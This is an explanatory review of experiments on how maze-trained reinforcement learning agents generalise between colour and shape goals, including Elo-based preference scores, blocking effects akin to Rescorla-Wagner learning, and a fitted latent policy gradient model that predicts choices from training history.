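To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three colour channels, which gives the agents more ways to find the line. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

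Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating very well. The white gem matches the training object exactly in colour, and the yellow line matches it in shape and in two of the three colour channels. This agent's choice looks like the colour preference that Langosco and colleagues reported, but any explanation based on a general preference for colour over shape must also account for the other 511 agents.

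Agent-2875 did worse than an agent moving at random when each line was visible in only one colour channel, such as a red line and a green line. However, it was strongly attracted to purple lines, which are visible in the red and blue channels. Its problem with single-channel lines was a capability failure rather than a different goal, and nothing in its training on white lines would have revealed it.

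Some odd results are bound to appear by chance in a search this large. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but these preferences were so close to even that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed the cycle to statistical noise. Agent-439's strong preference over 1,000 levels is much harder to dismiss as noise.

If agents like it really occur about once in 512 training runs, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one, rising to about 18 per cent with 100 agents. Most experiments on agents use too few seeds to detect behaviour this rare, and studies of a single trained network can't detect variation between seeds at all. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), which studied a single trained network, a Minecraft-playing agent called VPT, acknowledges that retraining with a different seed might produce an agent that responds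 differently to an unusual scene, such as a villager standing under leaves.

### What the yellow gem says about simplicity and salience

Replacing the red line with a green one affected the agents' choices, which should not have happened if they had chosen the yellow gem because "yellow" is a simpler cue than "line". This simplicity hypothesis had seemed to fit at first because an agent receives colour directly in its input but has to learn to recognise shape. Scimeca and colleagues had also found that image classifiers needed far fewer parameters to learn colour than shape.

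The simplicity hypothesis is more plausible as an explanation of why some agents relied mainly on one colour channel, because a rule that looks for brightness in one channel is simpler than a rule that requires both red and green. It can't explain which channel they used, because a rule about red is exactly as simple as a rule about green. It also doesn't explain why many agents seemed to use both.

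The salience hypothesis can explain more of the differences between conditions, since the background and the colour encoding affect how clearly an object stands out to the network. It also explains why the original test favoured the gem, which was visible more often than the line. But it does little to explain why two agents trained on the same kind of images come to prefer different objects, unless small differences in their starting weights or early experience change which channel each learns from first. That seems plausible, though nobody measured it here.

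These results also do not show that agents generally rely on colour channels and have no use for shape. Photographs rarely contain colours that appear in only one or two channels, so the effect may be much weaker outside simple games. Each training maze held only one object to reach, so an agent never had to tell a line from any other shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their simplified maze may not have been varied enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalisation, and they expect agents in more complex visual environments to show a real preference between colour and shape. Brown and Young later found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour, even in simple mazes.

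## Which colours and shapes do agents generalise from, and how does earlier training change this?

Brown and Young trained maze agents on 12 goals, so one colour or shape can be compared with another. They also trained copies of these agents on a second goal to see how the first goal affects later learning.

### Twelve goals and 276 pairs of objects

Their mazes are 8 by 8 grids in which each square has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent receives a 128 by 128 pixel image, so every square, and any object on it, is 16 pixels wide. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps give a reward of -0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached anything.

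Each goal is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Brown and Young used PPO to train one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue second goals because they expected the same results as for red, since red and blue each occupy one colour channel. Their findings about salience and training history come from these 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. The other 190 of their 298 agents trained with a distractor, an object that brings no reward.

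The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave four colours and six shapes, which make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

### Turning choices into scores

To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, a rating that chess players use to compare strength. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the probability that the agent chooses $A$ is

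$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent.

An episode can also end without the agent reaching either object, so "no object" has a score too, fixed at zero. Suppose an agent reaches $A$ in 70 episodes, $B$ in 20 and neither in 10. This counts as three contests: $A$ beats $B$ by 70 to 20, $A$ beats "no object" by 70 to 10, and $B$ beats "no object" by 20 to 10. From these results alone, $A$ would score 338 and $B$ would score 120. Most objects had negative scores, because agents usually didn't pursue them.

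A single score per object can describe an agent only if its choices are consistent. For example, an agent that prefers $A$ to $B$ by 3 to 1 and $B$ to $C$ by 2 to 1 must prefer $A$ to $C$ by 6 to 1. Training doesn't require this consistency, because it never made an agent choose between two rewarded objects. Brown and Young tested for it by fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicting the rest. Among the remaining pairs whose two rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of cases.

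Some of the errors must be noise. An agent with no preference would still split 100 episodes 55 to 45, or more unevenly, over a third of the time, and no score could predict which object it would reach more often. The result is therefore good evidence that most of the agents' preferences in these mazes follow a stable ranking. This is a modest kind of coherence, because a network that computes an attraction for each object separately and heads for the object with the stronger attraction would pass the test without representing a goal or weighing up the alternatives.

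### Shape usually outweighs colour

To measure how much an agent values a feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that have it. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across the 12 agents with one stage of training, shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black had the weakest.

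These averages slightly favour shape. The test objects include four crosses but six red objects, so the red cross makes up a quarter of the average for crosses and only a sixth of the average for red. If an agent valued the two features equally and added their values, its average for crosses would be about 7 per cent higher. This difference is too small to explain the cross's lead. The predictive model that Brown and Young later fitted to all 298 agents gives a similar order, with strengths of 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Shape therefore outweighs colour on average, but the diamond is weaker than red or blue.

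Black probably comes last because the walls are black too, so an agent can't earn the reward just by going to black things. Black is therefore less predictive than the other features as well as harder to pick out, and its low score is weak evidence of how networks choose between equally good cues. Without black, the gap between colour and shape is considerably smaller.

The result for red and blue goals is a problem for the simplicity hypothesis. If colour needs far fewer parameters than shape in these mazes, as Scimeca and colleagues found for image classifiers, agents should have relied on red and blue more than on any shape. Nobody has counted the parameters each cue needs in these mazes, but a rule for finding a red square among black walls seems about as simple as a visual rule can be.

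Simplicity also doesn't easily explain why the cross is clearly stronger than the plus. One is roughly the other turned by 45 degrees, so "go to the cross" and "go to the plus" are equally simple to describe. Diagonal strokes may be easier for a network to pick out among square walls when its input is a grid of pixels. But the diamond has diagonal edges and is the weakest of the four training shapes, so this can't be the whole explanation. The diamond may be weak because it is filled in. A filled shape shows more of its colour than one made of thin strokes, which could make the colour easier to learn from. Training with an outlined diamond would test this.

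All these results are consistent with the salience hypothesis, but they don't test it properly. Brown and Young call the cross salient because agents generalise from it. They did not measure how fast an agent learns from shape alone or colour alone, so "salient" describes the agents' preference but doesn't explain it.

Training on one feature can also change the value of another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. In their fitted model, training on a diamond raises the value of circles, although no agent had seen a circle in training, and training on a cross lowers the value of rings. The first effect isn't surprising, because a filled diamond and a circle look much alike at this size. But training on a diamond barely changes the value of a hollow diamond, so how similar two shapes look to people is a poor guide to whether a network will confuse them.

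### Why the 2022 agents chose colour

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze agent, which preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Network | IMPALA, a convolutional network | A different network with three convolutional layers |
| Image | 64 by 64 pixels | 128 by 128 pixels |
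| Width of a maze square | 2 to 3 pixels in the largest mazes | 16 pixels |
| Training colour | Yellow, in two channels | Black, or red or blue in one channel |
| Visibility | Line missing about half the time | Objects drawn at full size |

Object size may explain why agents favour colour over shape. A single pixel is enough to show that an object is yellow, but in the largest of the 2022 mazes each object covered only a few pixels, which can hardly show that it is a line. An agent trained on such images has much more opportunity to learn colour than shape.

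However, size and visibility can't fully explain the agents' choices. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 5 by 5 mazes, each square was about 13 pixels wide, nearly as wide as Brown and Young's, and most agents still chose the yellow gem. An agent that relied on the green channel could barely detect a red line in these mazes, whatever its shape.

The floor may have prevented this in Brown and Young's mazes. Black goals would be invisible on a black floor, so the floor must be lighter. If it is bright in all three channels, as white is, a red object is dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue object is dark in the red and green ones. Red and blue crosses would then both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, so a network that learnt to find a red cross there would also detect a blue one. This would make shape a better guide to objects in new colours than it was in the earlier mazes.

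That explanation is an inference, because no one has varied the network, the image size and the colours one at a time to see how much each contributes. Running Brown and Young's experiment with single-channel goals on a black floor would be a simple first test.

### Shape and texture in image classifiers

Brown and Young say the preference for shape they found agrees with earlier work on the inductive biases of convolutional networks. One of the two papers they cite, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), borrows a test from research on how children learn words. The researchers gave a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, pictures of an object, a second object with the same shape and a third with the same colour. They then recorded which of the other two was closer to the first in the network's internal features.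 The network matched by shape 68 per cent of the time in one set of pictures and 97 per cent in another.

Training produced this preference. In the first set of pictures, 15 networks that differed only in their seeds matched by shape an average of 45 per cent of the time at the start of training and 63 per cent by the end. The final figure had a standard deviation of about 5 points between networks, although all of them classified ordinary photographs almost equally well. ImageNet's labels name kinds of object, which usually differ in shape, so shape helps a network predict the labels.

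In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained a small convolutional network on coloured polygons with various textures. Before training, the network matched new objects by shape 38 per cent of the time, by colour 42 per cent and by texture 20 per cent. When the labels followed shape, training on just six examples of each of eight categories raised shape matches to 75 per cent. When the labels followed colour, networks developed a colour bias instead, and needed less data to do so. This suggests that colour was, if anything, easier to learn than shape in those pictures, so the paper only weakly supports a built-in preference for shape.

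Even a network's preference before training depended on the image encoding. When Feinman and Lake drew texture into the three colour channels, a network with random weights already preferred shape, so they put texture in a fourth channel instead.

Geirhos and colleagues reported that image classifiers favour texture over shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether this is because texture is easier for networks to learn. It used pictures of large letters made of small copies of another letter. The large letter counted as the shape and the small ones as the texture. Two standard networks learnt to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The texture bias came mainly from the training images. Training on random crops, which often cut off an object's outline, increased it. Distorting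 the colours, adding blur and noise, using larger crops and training for longer raised a ResNet-50's share of shape-based choices from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent.

The test can also affect which cue networks seem to prefer. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) made the pictures and procedure more like the tests psychologists give to children, and networks then preferred shape to texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that the pictures in the original test had texture in the background as well as on the object, so the texture cue covered more of the image. In their own tests, networks relied most on shape for ordinary photographs, colour for medical images and texture for satellite and aerial images.

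Convolutional networks, then, seem unlikely to have one fixed order of preference. Brown and Young's result is in some ways more informative about inductive bias than the earlier papers they cite, because red and cross predicted the reward equally well for an agent trained on a red cross. Labels that follow shape therefore can't explain why that agent preferred crosses. But the preference may depend on these particular pictures as much as on the network.

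### What remains after a second goal

Brown and Young found that an agent's first goal had a lasting effect after it trained on a second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Neural networks often lose what they have learnt when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so one might have expected the agent to pursue only its second goal.

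To check that the first goal caused this, they compared agents whose training differed in only one feature of that goal, such as blue instead of another colour. A feature scored much higher if agents had trained on it in the first stage, even though it was absent from the second. This also explains why agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more of the test objects.

The attraction to blue diamonds probably persists because the agent loses nothing by keeping it in the second stage, where the maze contains only a red cross. Training there can weaken the attraction only as a side effect, by changing parts of the network that both goals use.

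The outcome is different when the two goals share a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. Across the two-stage agents, a shared feature gained value, while the new feature that came with it gained much less than it did when the two goals had nothing in common.

The order of the goals therefore matters when they share a feature. Agents often valued the cross much less when it came in the second goal than when it came in the first. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young did not find strong order effects.

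### Overshadowing and blocking

Similar effects occur in animal conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue, such as a light, predicts an outcome, such as food. In overshadowing, two cues appear together from the start, and the animal learns less about each than if that cue had appeared alone. In blocking, the animal first learns that the light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before the food, and the animal learns little about the tone.

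The Rescorla-Wagner rule, from 1972, explains both effects. After each trial, the strength $V_i$ of every cue that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the cue's salience, $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the total strength the outcome can support. The sum covers all the cues present, so the bracketed term is the part of the outcome the animal did not expect. This shared error updates the strength of every cue present, and it shrinks as their combined strength approaches $\lambda$.

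Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, and $\alpha\beta$ is 0.2 for the light and 0.1 for the tone. If both cues appear from the start, the light gains 0.2 on the first trial and the tone gains 0.1. The error is now 0.7, so on the second trial they gain 0.14 and 0.07. They end at about 0.67 and 0.33, whereas the tone alone would have reached 1. If the light appears alone for ten trials first, it reaches 0.89. When the tone is then added, the remaining 0.11 is split between the two cues, and the tone ends at about 0.04.

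In *PALMS* (2026), a program for simulating such models, the rule reproduced blocking in a design based on an experiment with rats. One cue preceded a mild shock on 12 trials, and then a second cue joined it. The second cue remained comparatively weak, even in a version where it was more salient. Similarly, the cross is the strongest feature on its own but gained little when it joined a feature the agent already valued.

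*Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) shows both effects in a recurrent neural network. Scaling up one cue's input made that cue end up stronger, much as a larger input does in a classifier.

The rule can be applied directly to the maze goals by treating each colour and shape as a cue, giving all cues the same salience, and training until the values of the current goal's features add up to 1.

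| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If training starts with a red diamond, red and diamond each reach a value of 0.5. The red cross then starts the second stage with a value of 0.5 from red, and red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally. Red rises to 0.75, while cross reaches only 0.25, half what it would have reached without the first stage. Diamond stays at 0.5 because it is absent from the second stage. Reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross. When the two goals share no features, each stage starts from an error of 1, so the order makes no difference.

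This small calculation reproduces persistence, strengthening, inhibition and the order effect without any difference in salience. Brown and Young note the resemblance to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which partly inspired their predictive model. The match is impressive for such a simple rule, but the table does not cover feature confusion. It also makes persistence look more certain than it is, because the rule never changes the associative strength of an absent cue, while a network can overwrite an old preference as it learns a new one.

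Blocking requires the shared error. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) compares error-correcting rules with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a cue by the same amount at every pairing, however well the outcome was already predicted. The Hebbian rule produces no blocking when the two cues have separate representations.

In PPO, the advantage is a plausible counterpart to this error, because it also shrinks once the reward is expected. An agent that already goes to red things would then get little signal for learning the cross shape, as in gradient starvation. The learning curves support this. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some pipelines it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

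Psychologists disagree about whether blocking prevents learning or only hides it. On one view, the animal learns about the tone but responds weakly because the light is a better predictor. An agent's network might likewise encode the cross without acting on it. One could test this by training the agent in mazes where red objects bring no reward, then offering it crosses in other colours. If it then pursued crosses more often than before, without any new training on them, it must have learnt more about the cross than its earlier choices showed.

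### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Brown and Young also relate their findings to two effects studied in neural networks that train for a long time or on several tasks. The first is primacy bias, in which early training data has an outsized influence on what a deep reinforcement learning agent learns. The second is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn anything new. Researchers have linked this loss to units that stop responding.

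Both explanations fit the general pattern that the first goal lasts and the agent learns the second less fully, but neither accounts well for the role of the shared feature. If the first 3 million steps had made the network less able to learn, the agent should have learned the second goal less fully whatever the first goal was. If early experience simply had more influence, reversing the order of two unrelated goals should have noticeably changed the agent's values. Instead, the agent mainly had trouble learning the second goal's new feature when that goal's other feature was familiar, and order had a strong effect only in those cases.

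Blocking is therefore the better explanation for inhibition in these mazes, but this doesn't rule out the other effects. Two stages may be too few for a loss of plasticity to show, and an agent trained on ten goals in a row might learn the last one poorly even if it had nothing in common with the others. An experiment could separate the explanations by resetting or replacing parts of the network between stages to restore its ability to learn. This should help with all new goals if lost plasticity is the cause, but it should do little about blocking as long as the agent keeps pursuing the familiar feature.

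### One training run per pipeline

These results come from one type of convolutional network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young expect the preference for shape to depend on the network, and suggest that salience and earlier values might matter less after much longer training. The history effects seem more likely to apply to other set-ups, because they depend on learning from a shared error and not on how a particular set of filters responds to a cross. They still need testing with other algorithms, particularly those that learn the value of each action and choose the action with the highest value.

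A more immediate problem is that Brown and Young trained each pipeline with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed changed maze agents' preferences, so a single agent's preferences, such as one agent's preference for red objects over diamonds, may be partly due to chance. Brown and Young argue that training many related pipelines serves a similar purpose to repeating seeds. This is partly true, but the related pipelines support some findings much more than others.

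The ranking of features by average score is the result most vulnerable to chance, because each shape appears in only three of the 12 agents with one stage of training, and each colour in four. A couple of unusual runs could change the order of the plus and the ring, or exaggerate the cross's lead. The fitted strengths are estimated from all 298 agents, which makes the broad order more credible.

There are more two-stage agents, but they aren't independent, because all 96 started as copies of the same 12. If chance left the red-diamond agent unusually drawn to red, all eight of its copies began their second stage with the same quirk, so the standard errors may be too small. But each of the 12 has some copies whose second goal shares a feature with the first and some whose second goal doesn't, so its quirks affect both sides of the comparison. Luck is much less likely to explain the inhibition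 than to explain the exact ranking of shapes.

Training the 12 one-stage agents with ten seeds each would take 120 runs of 3 million steps, only slightly more than the 108 runs used for the main findings. This would show how much of the difference between a cross and a diamond remains when the seed changes.

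## Can an agent's choices in a new environment be predicted from its training?

If salience and training history explain the preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents, then the list of goals an agent trained on should be enough to calculate its choices. Brown and Young calculate them with a method they call latent policy gradients, which replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

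### From features to choices

The model describes each object with a list $\phi$ of ten binary values, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. A second list, $w$, holds ten latent values that represent what the agent has learnt so far. These latent values exist only in the model and can't be read off the network.

A ten-by-ten table $S$, the saliency matrix, turns the latent values into feature values. The product $Sw$ is a list with one value for each colour and shape, and an object is worth the sum of the values of its two features:

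$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

Each agent has its own $w$, but all agents share one $S$. If a feature has a large entry in $S$, a small change in $w$ changes its value a lot, so the feature gains value quickly during training. Entries off the diagonal link different features, so training on diamonds can raise the value of circles.

The values give the probability of each outcome when the agent is in a maze with objects $A$ and $B$:

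$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, because reaching nothing has a fixed value of zero. This formula, called a softmax, is the Elo formula in different units. One unit of $v$ corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

### Simulating training

In the simplest case, the training maze contains only the goal. If the goal is worth $v_g$, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $p = e^{v_g}/(1+e^{v_g})$. A simulation that simply maximised $p$ would raise $v_g$ for ever, so Brown and Young add a bonus for uncertainty and maximise

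$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $h(p)$ is highest when $p$ is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain, and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. The slope of $h$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $-v_g$, so the slope of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1-\tau v_g$. The chain rule then gives the direction in which training moves the latent values:

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v_g)\; p(1-p)\; S^{T}\phi.$$

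Here $S^T$ is $S$ with its rows and columns swapped. The middle factor, $p(1-p)$, is always positive, so the movement stops only when $v_g = 1/\tau$. Training makes the goal more attractive when $v_g$ is below that value and less attractive when it is above. Brown and Young's fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the goal ends up worth about 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches it about 81 per cent of the time. They take this to mean that the model represents the agents as moderately effective.

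The last factor, $S^T\phi$, does not change during a stage, so $w$ moves in a straight line until it reaches the set of all latent values that make the goal worth exactly $1/\tau$. With ten latent values, this set is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The path meets the hyperplane at a right angle, so it is the shortest route there, and the move is called a projection. A second stage projects $w$ from where the first stage left it onto the hyperplane for the new goal.

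In this picture, early goals persist because training makes the smallest change to $w$ that gets the new goal to its required value and leaves everything else unchanged.

Multiplying the change in $w$ by $S$ gives the change in the feature values:

$$\text{change in values} = \left(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_g\right)\frac{SS^{T}\phi}{\phi\cdot SS^{T}\phi}.$$

The bracketed term is the goal's shortfall when the stage begins, and the fraction divides it among the features. If $S$ were diagonal, the goal's colour and shape would share the shortfall in proportion to the squares of their entries, as cues share the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

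When a maze also contains a distractor, the simulated agent can choose the goal, the distractor or neither, and the training update gains a second term that lowers the value of the distractor's features. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond and all feature values start at zero. The first update then raises the value of cross twice as much as that of red, because red belongs to both objects, and lowers the value of diamond.

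### A worked example

Brown and Young publish the fitted $SS^T$, so anyone can calculate the model's predictions for a given history. For a red cross, the relevant entries are 4.516 for red with itself, 8.882 for cross with itself and −0.414 for red with cross. Starting all the latent values at zero keeps the arithmetic short.

The denominator is $4.516 + 8.882 - 2 \times 0.414 = 12.570$. The shortfall is the full 1.433 because the goal starts with no value. Red's share is $(4.516-0.414)/12.570$, or about 33 per cent, and cross's is about 67 per cent. Red therefore ends at 0.47 and cross at 0.97.

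The off-diagonal entries also slightly change the values of features that were not in the goal. Blue falls to −0.07 and diamond to −0.05. A blue cross is then worth $0.97-0.07=0.90$ and a red diamond $0.47-0.05=0.42$, so the agent should usually follow the shape when the two cues conflict.

Suppose the agent trains on a red diamond first. That stage raises red to 0.80 and diamond to 0.63, and lowers cross to −0.20. When the red cross replaces the diamond, it is already worth 0.60 (0.80 from red minus 0.20 from cross). The shortfall is therefore 0.83 instead of 1.43, and cross starts below zero.

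| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Cross | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Blue | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Ring | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

The first two columns describe agents that finished their training on the same goal. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, both new to them, the agent with one stage of training should reach the cross in about 50 per cent of episodes and the ring in 29 per cent. The agent that began with the red diamond should reach the cross in 28 per cent and the ring in 51 per cent.

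The second column also implies that the agent should prefer its old goal, the red diamond, to the red cross, even though it has just finished training on the cross. The red diamond is worth $1.07+0.60=1.67$ and the red cross only 1.43, because the second stage raised the value of red, which both objects have, while the diamond shape kept nearly all the value it had gained earlier.

Starting every latent value at zero is a simplification. In the fitted model they start at −0.372, which gives an untrained agent about a 20 per cent chance of reaching a lone red cross. This changes the results considerably. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has a value of 0.57 and a red diamond −0.94, so the agent should mostly ignore the diamond. Real agents also ignored most of the test objects. Inhibition looks stronger from this start too, because the value of cross ends at 1.63 after one stage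 but at 0.28 if the red diamond came first.

### How Brown and Young fitted the model

The matrix $S$ has 55 adjustable entries, because Brown and Young set everything below its diagonal to zero. Otherwise, rotating the latent values would give a different $S$ with the same $SS^T$. Adding $\tau$ and the starting value brings the total to 57 numbers.

An outer loop chooses the 57 numbers. It starts with a guess, simulates an agent's whole training history in 100 small steps per stage, and compares the predicted outcomes with what the agent did. It then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to reduce the error. It repeats this for all 298 agents and all 276 pairs of objects, about 82,000 comparisons in total. No agent has parameters of its own, so two agents with the same list of goals and distractors always get the same prediction.

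The error measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_k \hat p_k \log(\hat p_k/q_k)$, where $\hat p_k$ is the share of episodes that ended in outcome $k$ and $q_k$ is the predicted share. It is zero when the predicted shares equal the observed ones.

### How good are the predictions?

The model's average loss was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for giving all three outcomes equal probability. Two models fitted to each agent's own choices had lower losses. One fits a separate value for every object, which takes 7,152 parameters, and its loss of 0.092 is the lowest possible for any model that uses the softmax formula with one value per object. The other fits ten feature values and adds them up, and its loss is 0.125.

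The model therefore closes about 79 per cent of the gap between uniform guessing and the best softmax model, without using an agent's own choices to set that agent's values. This is impressive for 57 numbers, but individual predictions are rough. On average, the model put about 20 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcomes, compared with 37 for uniform guessing.

Brown and Young also found that, excluding near-ties, the model was right 87.7 per cent of the time about which of two objects an agent would reach more often. When they removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest, the figure fell to 79.0 per cent.

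Rescaling can't change which object the model favours, so the fall presumably comes from a change in which pairs count as near-ties. If an agent reaches one object in 6 episodes out of 100 and the other in 3, the rates differ by only 3 points, but rescaling turns them into 67 and 33 per cent. The lower figure would then include many more pairs in which the agent hardly pursued either object and a few accidental steps could decide the result.

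The lower figure is also the one to compare with the 89.73 per cent that Elo scores achieved on held-out pairs, because both tests considered only the two objects. By that comparison, an agent's other choices still predict its behaviour much better than its training history does, but the training history is available before anyone has trained the agent.

### What the rival models test

A good fit doesn't show that every part of the model is necessary, so Brown and Young fitted four alternative models. They also fitted each model to simpler kinds of training and tested it on more complicated ones. Lower losses are better.

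| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order-blind | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Quadratic | 0.161 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Diagonal | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The memoryless model simulates only the last stage of training, so it would predict the same behaviour from every agent whose final training goal was a red cross. It is the least accurate of the four models, which is strong evidence that earlier goals also affect an agent's choices.

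The diagonal model has no links between features, so training can't change the value it gives to a colour or shape that no agent trained on. Half of the 24 test objects have such a feature (green, a circle or a hollow diamond). The diagonal model predicts choices less well than the model with links, which shows that feature confusion is real, or at least useful for prediction.

The quadratic model gives values to pairs of features, such as red and cross together, but does not include feature confusion. It does better than the diagonal model and worse than the full one. Brown and Young did not fit a model with both pairs and confusion, so it is hard to know how much adding pairs would improve the full model.

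The order-blind model uses all the goals but ignores their order, and its performance is surprisingly close to the full model's. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation between agents and that their model may not fully capture its effect.

Part of the reason is that order had few chances to matter. It doesn't apply to the one-stage agents. Of the 96 two-stage agents that trained without distractors, 48 had two goals with nothing in common and 8 trained on the same goal twice. Brown and Young found strong order effects among the remaining 40, whose goals shared one feature.

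The order-blind model also reproduces some of the inhibition. If training is simulated from zero on the red diamond and the red cross together until both are worth 1.43, cross ends at 0.48. The full model gives cross a value of 0.36 if the red cross came second and 0.82 if it came first, while the memoryless model gives 0.97 for the agent that finished on the red cross. An order-blind prediction can therefore be roughly right for one of the two sequences, in this case the one where the red cross came second.

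Order makes more difference in the test on two-stage agents. The full, order-blind and memoryless models are the same when there is only one stage, so fitting them to one-stage agents should give all three practically the same $S$. They then differ in how they treat the agent's history. Including the first goal reduces the loss from 0.264 to 0.202, and putting the goals in the right order reduces it further to 0.185. When Brown and Young fitted the models to all the agents, the order-blind model could adjust its $S$ to partly compensate for ignoring order.

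An experiment with more stages would be a stricter test of the projection account. If training kept alternating between a red diamond and a red cross, the simulated values would soon settle near the order-blind solution, with cross at about 0.48 whichever goal came first. The model also predicts that longer training on a single goal changes nothing once the goal has reached its final value. Brown and Young suggest that salience might matter less after much longer training, but their current model could not reproduce that effect.

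### Is the explanation circular?

The saliency matrix comes from the agents' choices. Cross has the largest entry in $SS^T$ because agents that trained on crosses went to crosses, so the salience of crosses does not seem to explain why they did.

Psychologists had a similar dispute about reward. Under the law of effect, an animal's response becomes stronger when a reinforcer, such as food, follows it. But psychologists usually identified reinforcers by whether they strengthened responses, so critics objected that the law amounted to "the animal learns because it learns".

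The best-known reply is Meehl's (1950) *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*. He imagines a Martian who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure and watches a rat learn to turn right in a T-shaped maze. Turning right brings the rat closer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a cup of sunflower seeds. By varying these one at a time, the Martian finds that only the seeds matter. So far he has learned only about one response in one maze, and calling the seeds a reinforcer just names what he found.

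The Martian then finds that the same seeds also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling. The definition didn't guarantee this, since the seeds might have worked only for right turns. Meehl's Weak Law of Effect is the general claim that whatever reinforces one learnable response will reinforce the others. To test it, one identifies a reinforcer in one situation and predicts its effect in another. Meehl points out that a single learnable response that the reinforcer failed to strengthen could count against the law.

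Brown and Young's transfer tests have the same structure. They fitted $S$ to one-stage agents and then applied it, without adjustment, to agents with two stages of training, where it roughly halved the loss of uniform guessing. The charge would apply if they had only used $S$ to describe the agents they fitted it to. $S$ also carried over from mazes without distractors to mazes with them, where the loss was hardly higher than when they fitted the model to all the data. Either test could have failed. The two-stage predictions, for example, would have been poor if features that won in one-stage training had shown no tendency to absorb the shortfall in a second stage.

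The first of these tests has a weakness. The two-stage agents began as copies of one-stage agents, so a chance quirk in an original could have influenced both $S$ and the behaviour of its copies. The model has little room to store such quirks because it has only 57 shared numbers, but new agents with new seeds would be a cleaner test.

The transfer is also narrower than one from a maze to a lever, because both sets of agents used the same network, the same kind of maze and the same drawings of crosses and rings. A stricter analogue would apply the fitted $S$ to a new type of level, or to a task in which the agent must avoid the object instead of reaching it.

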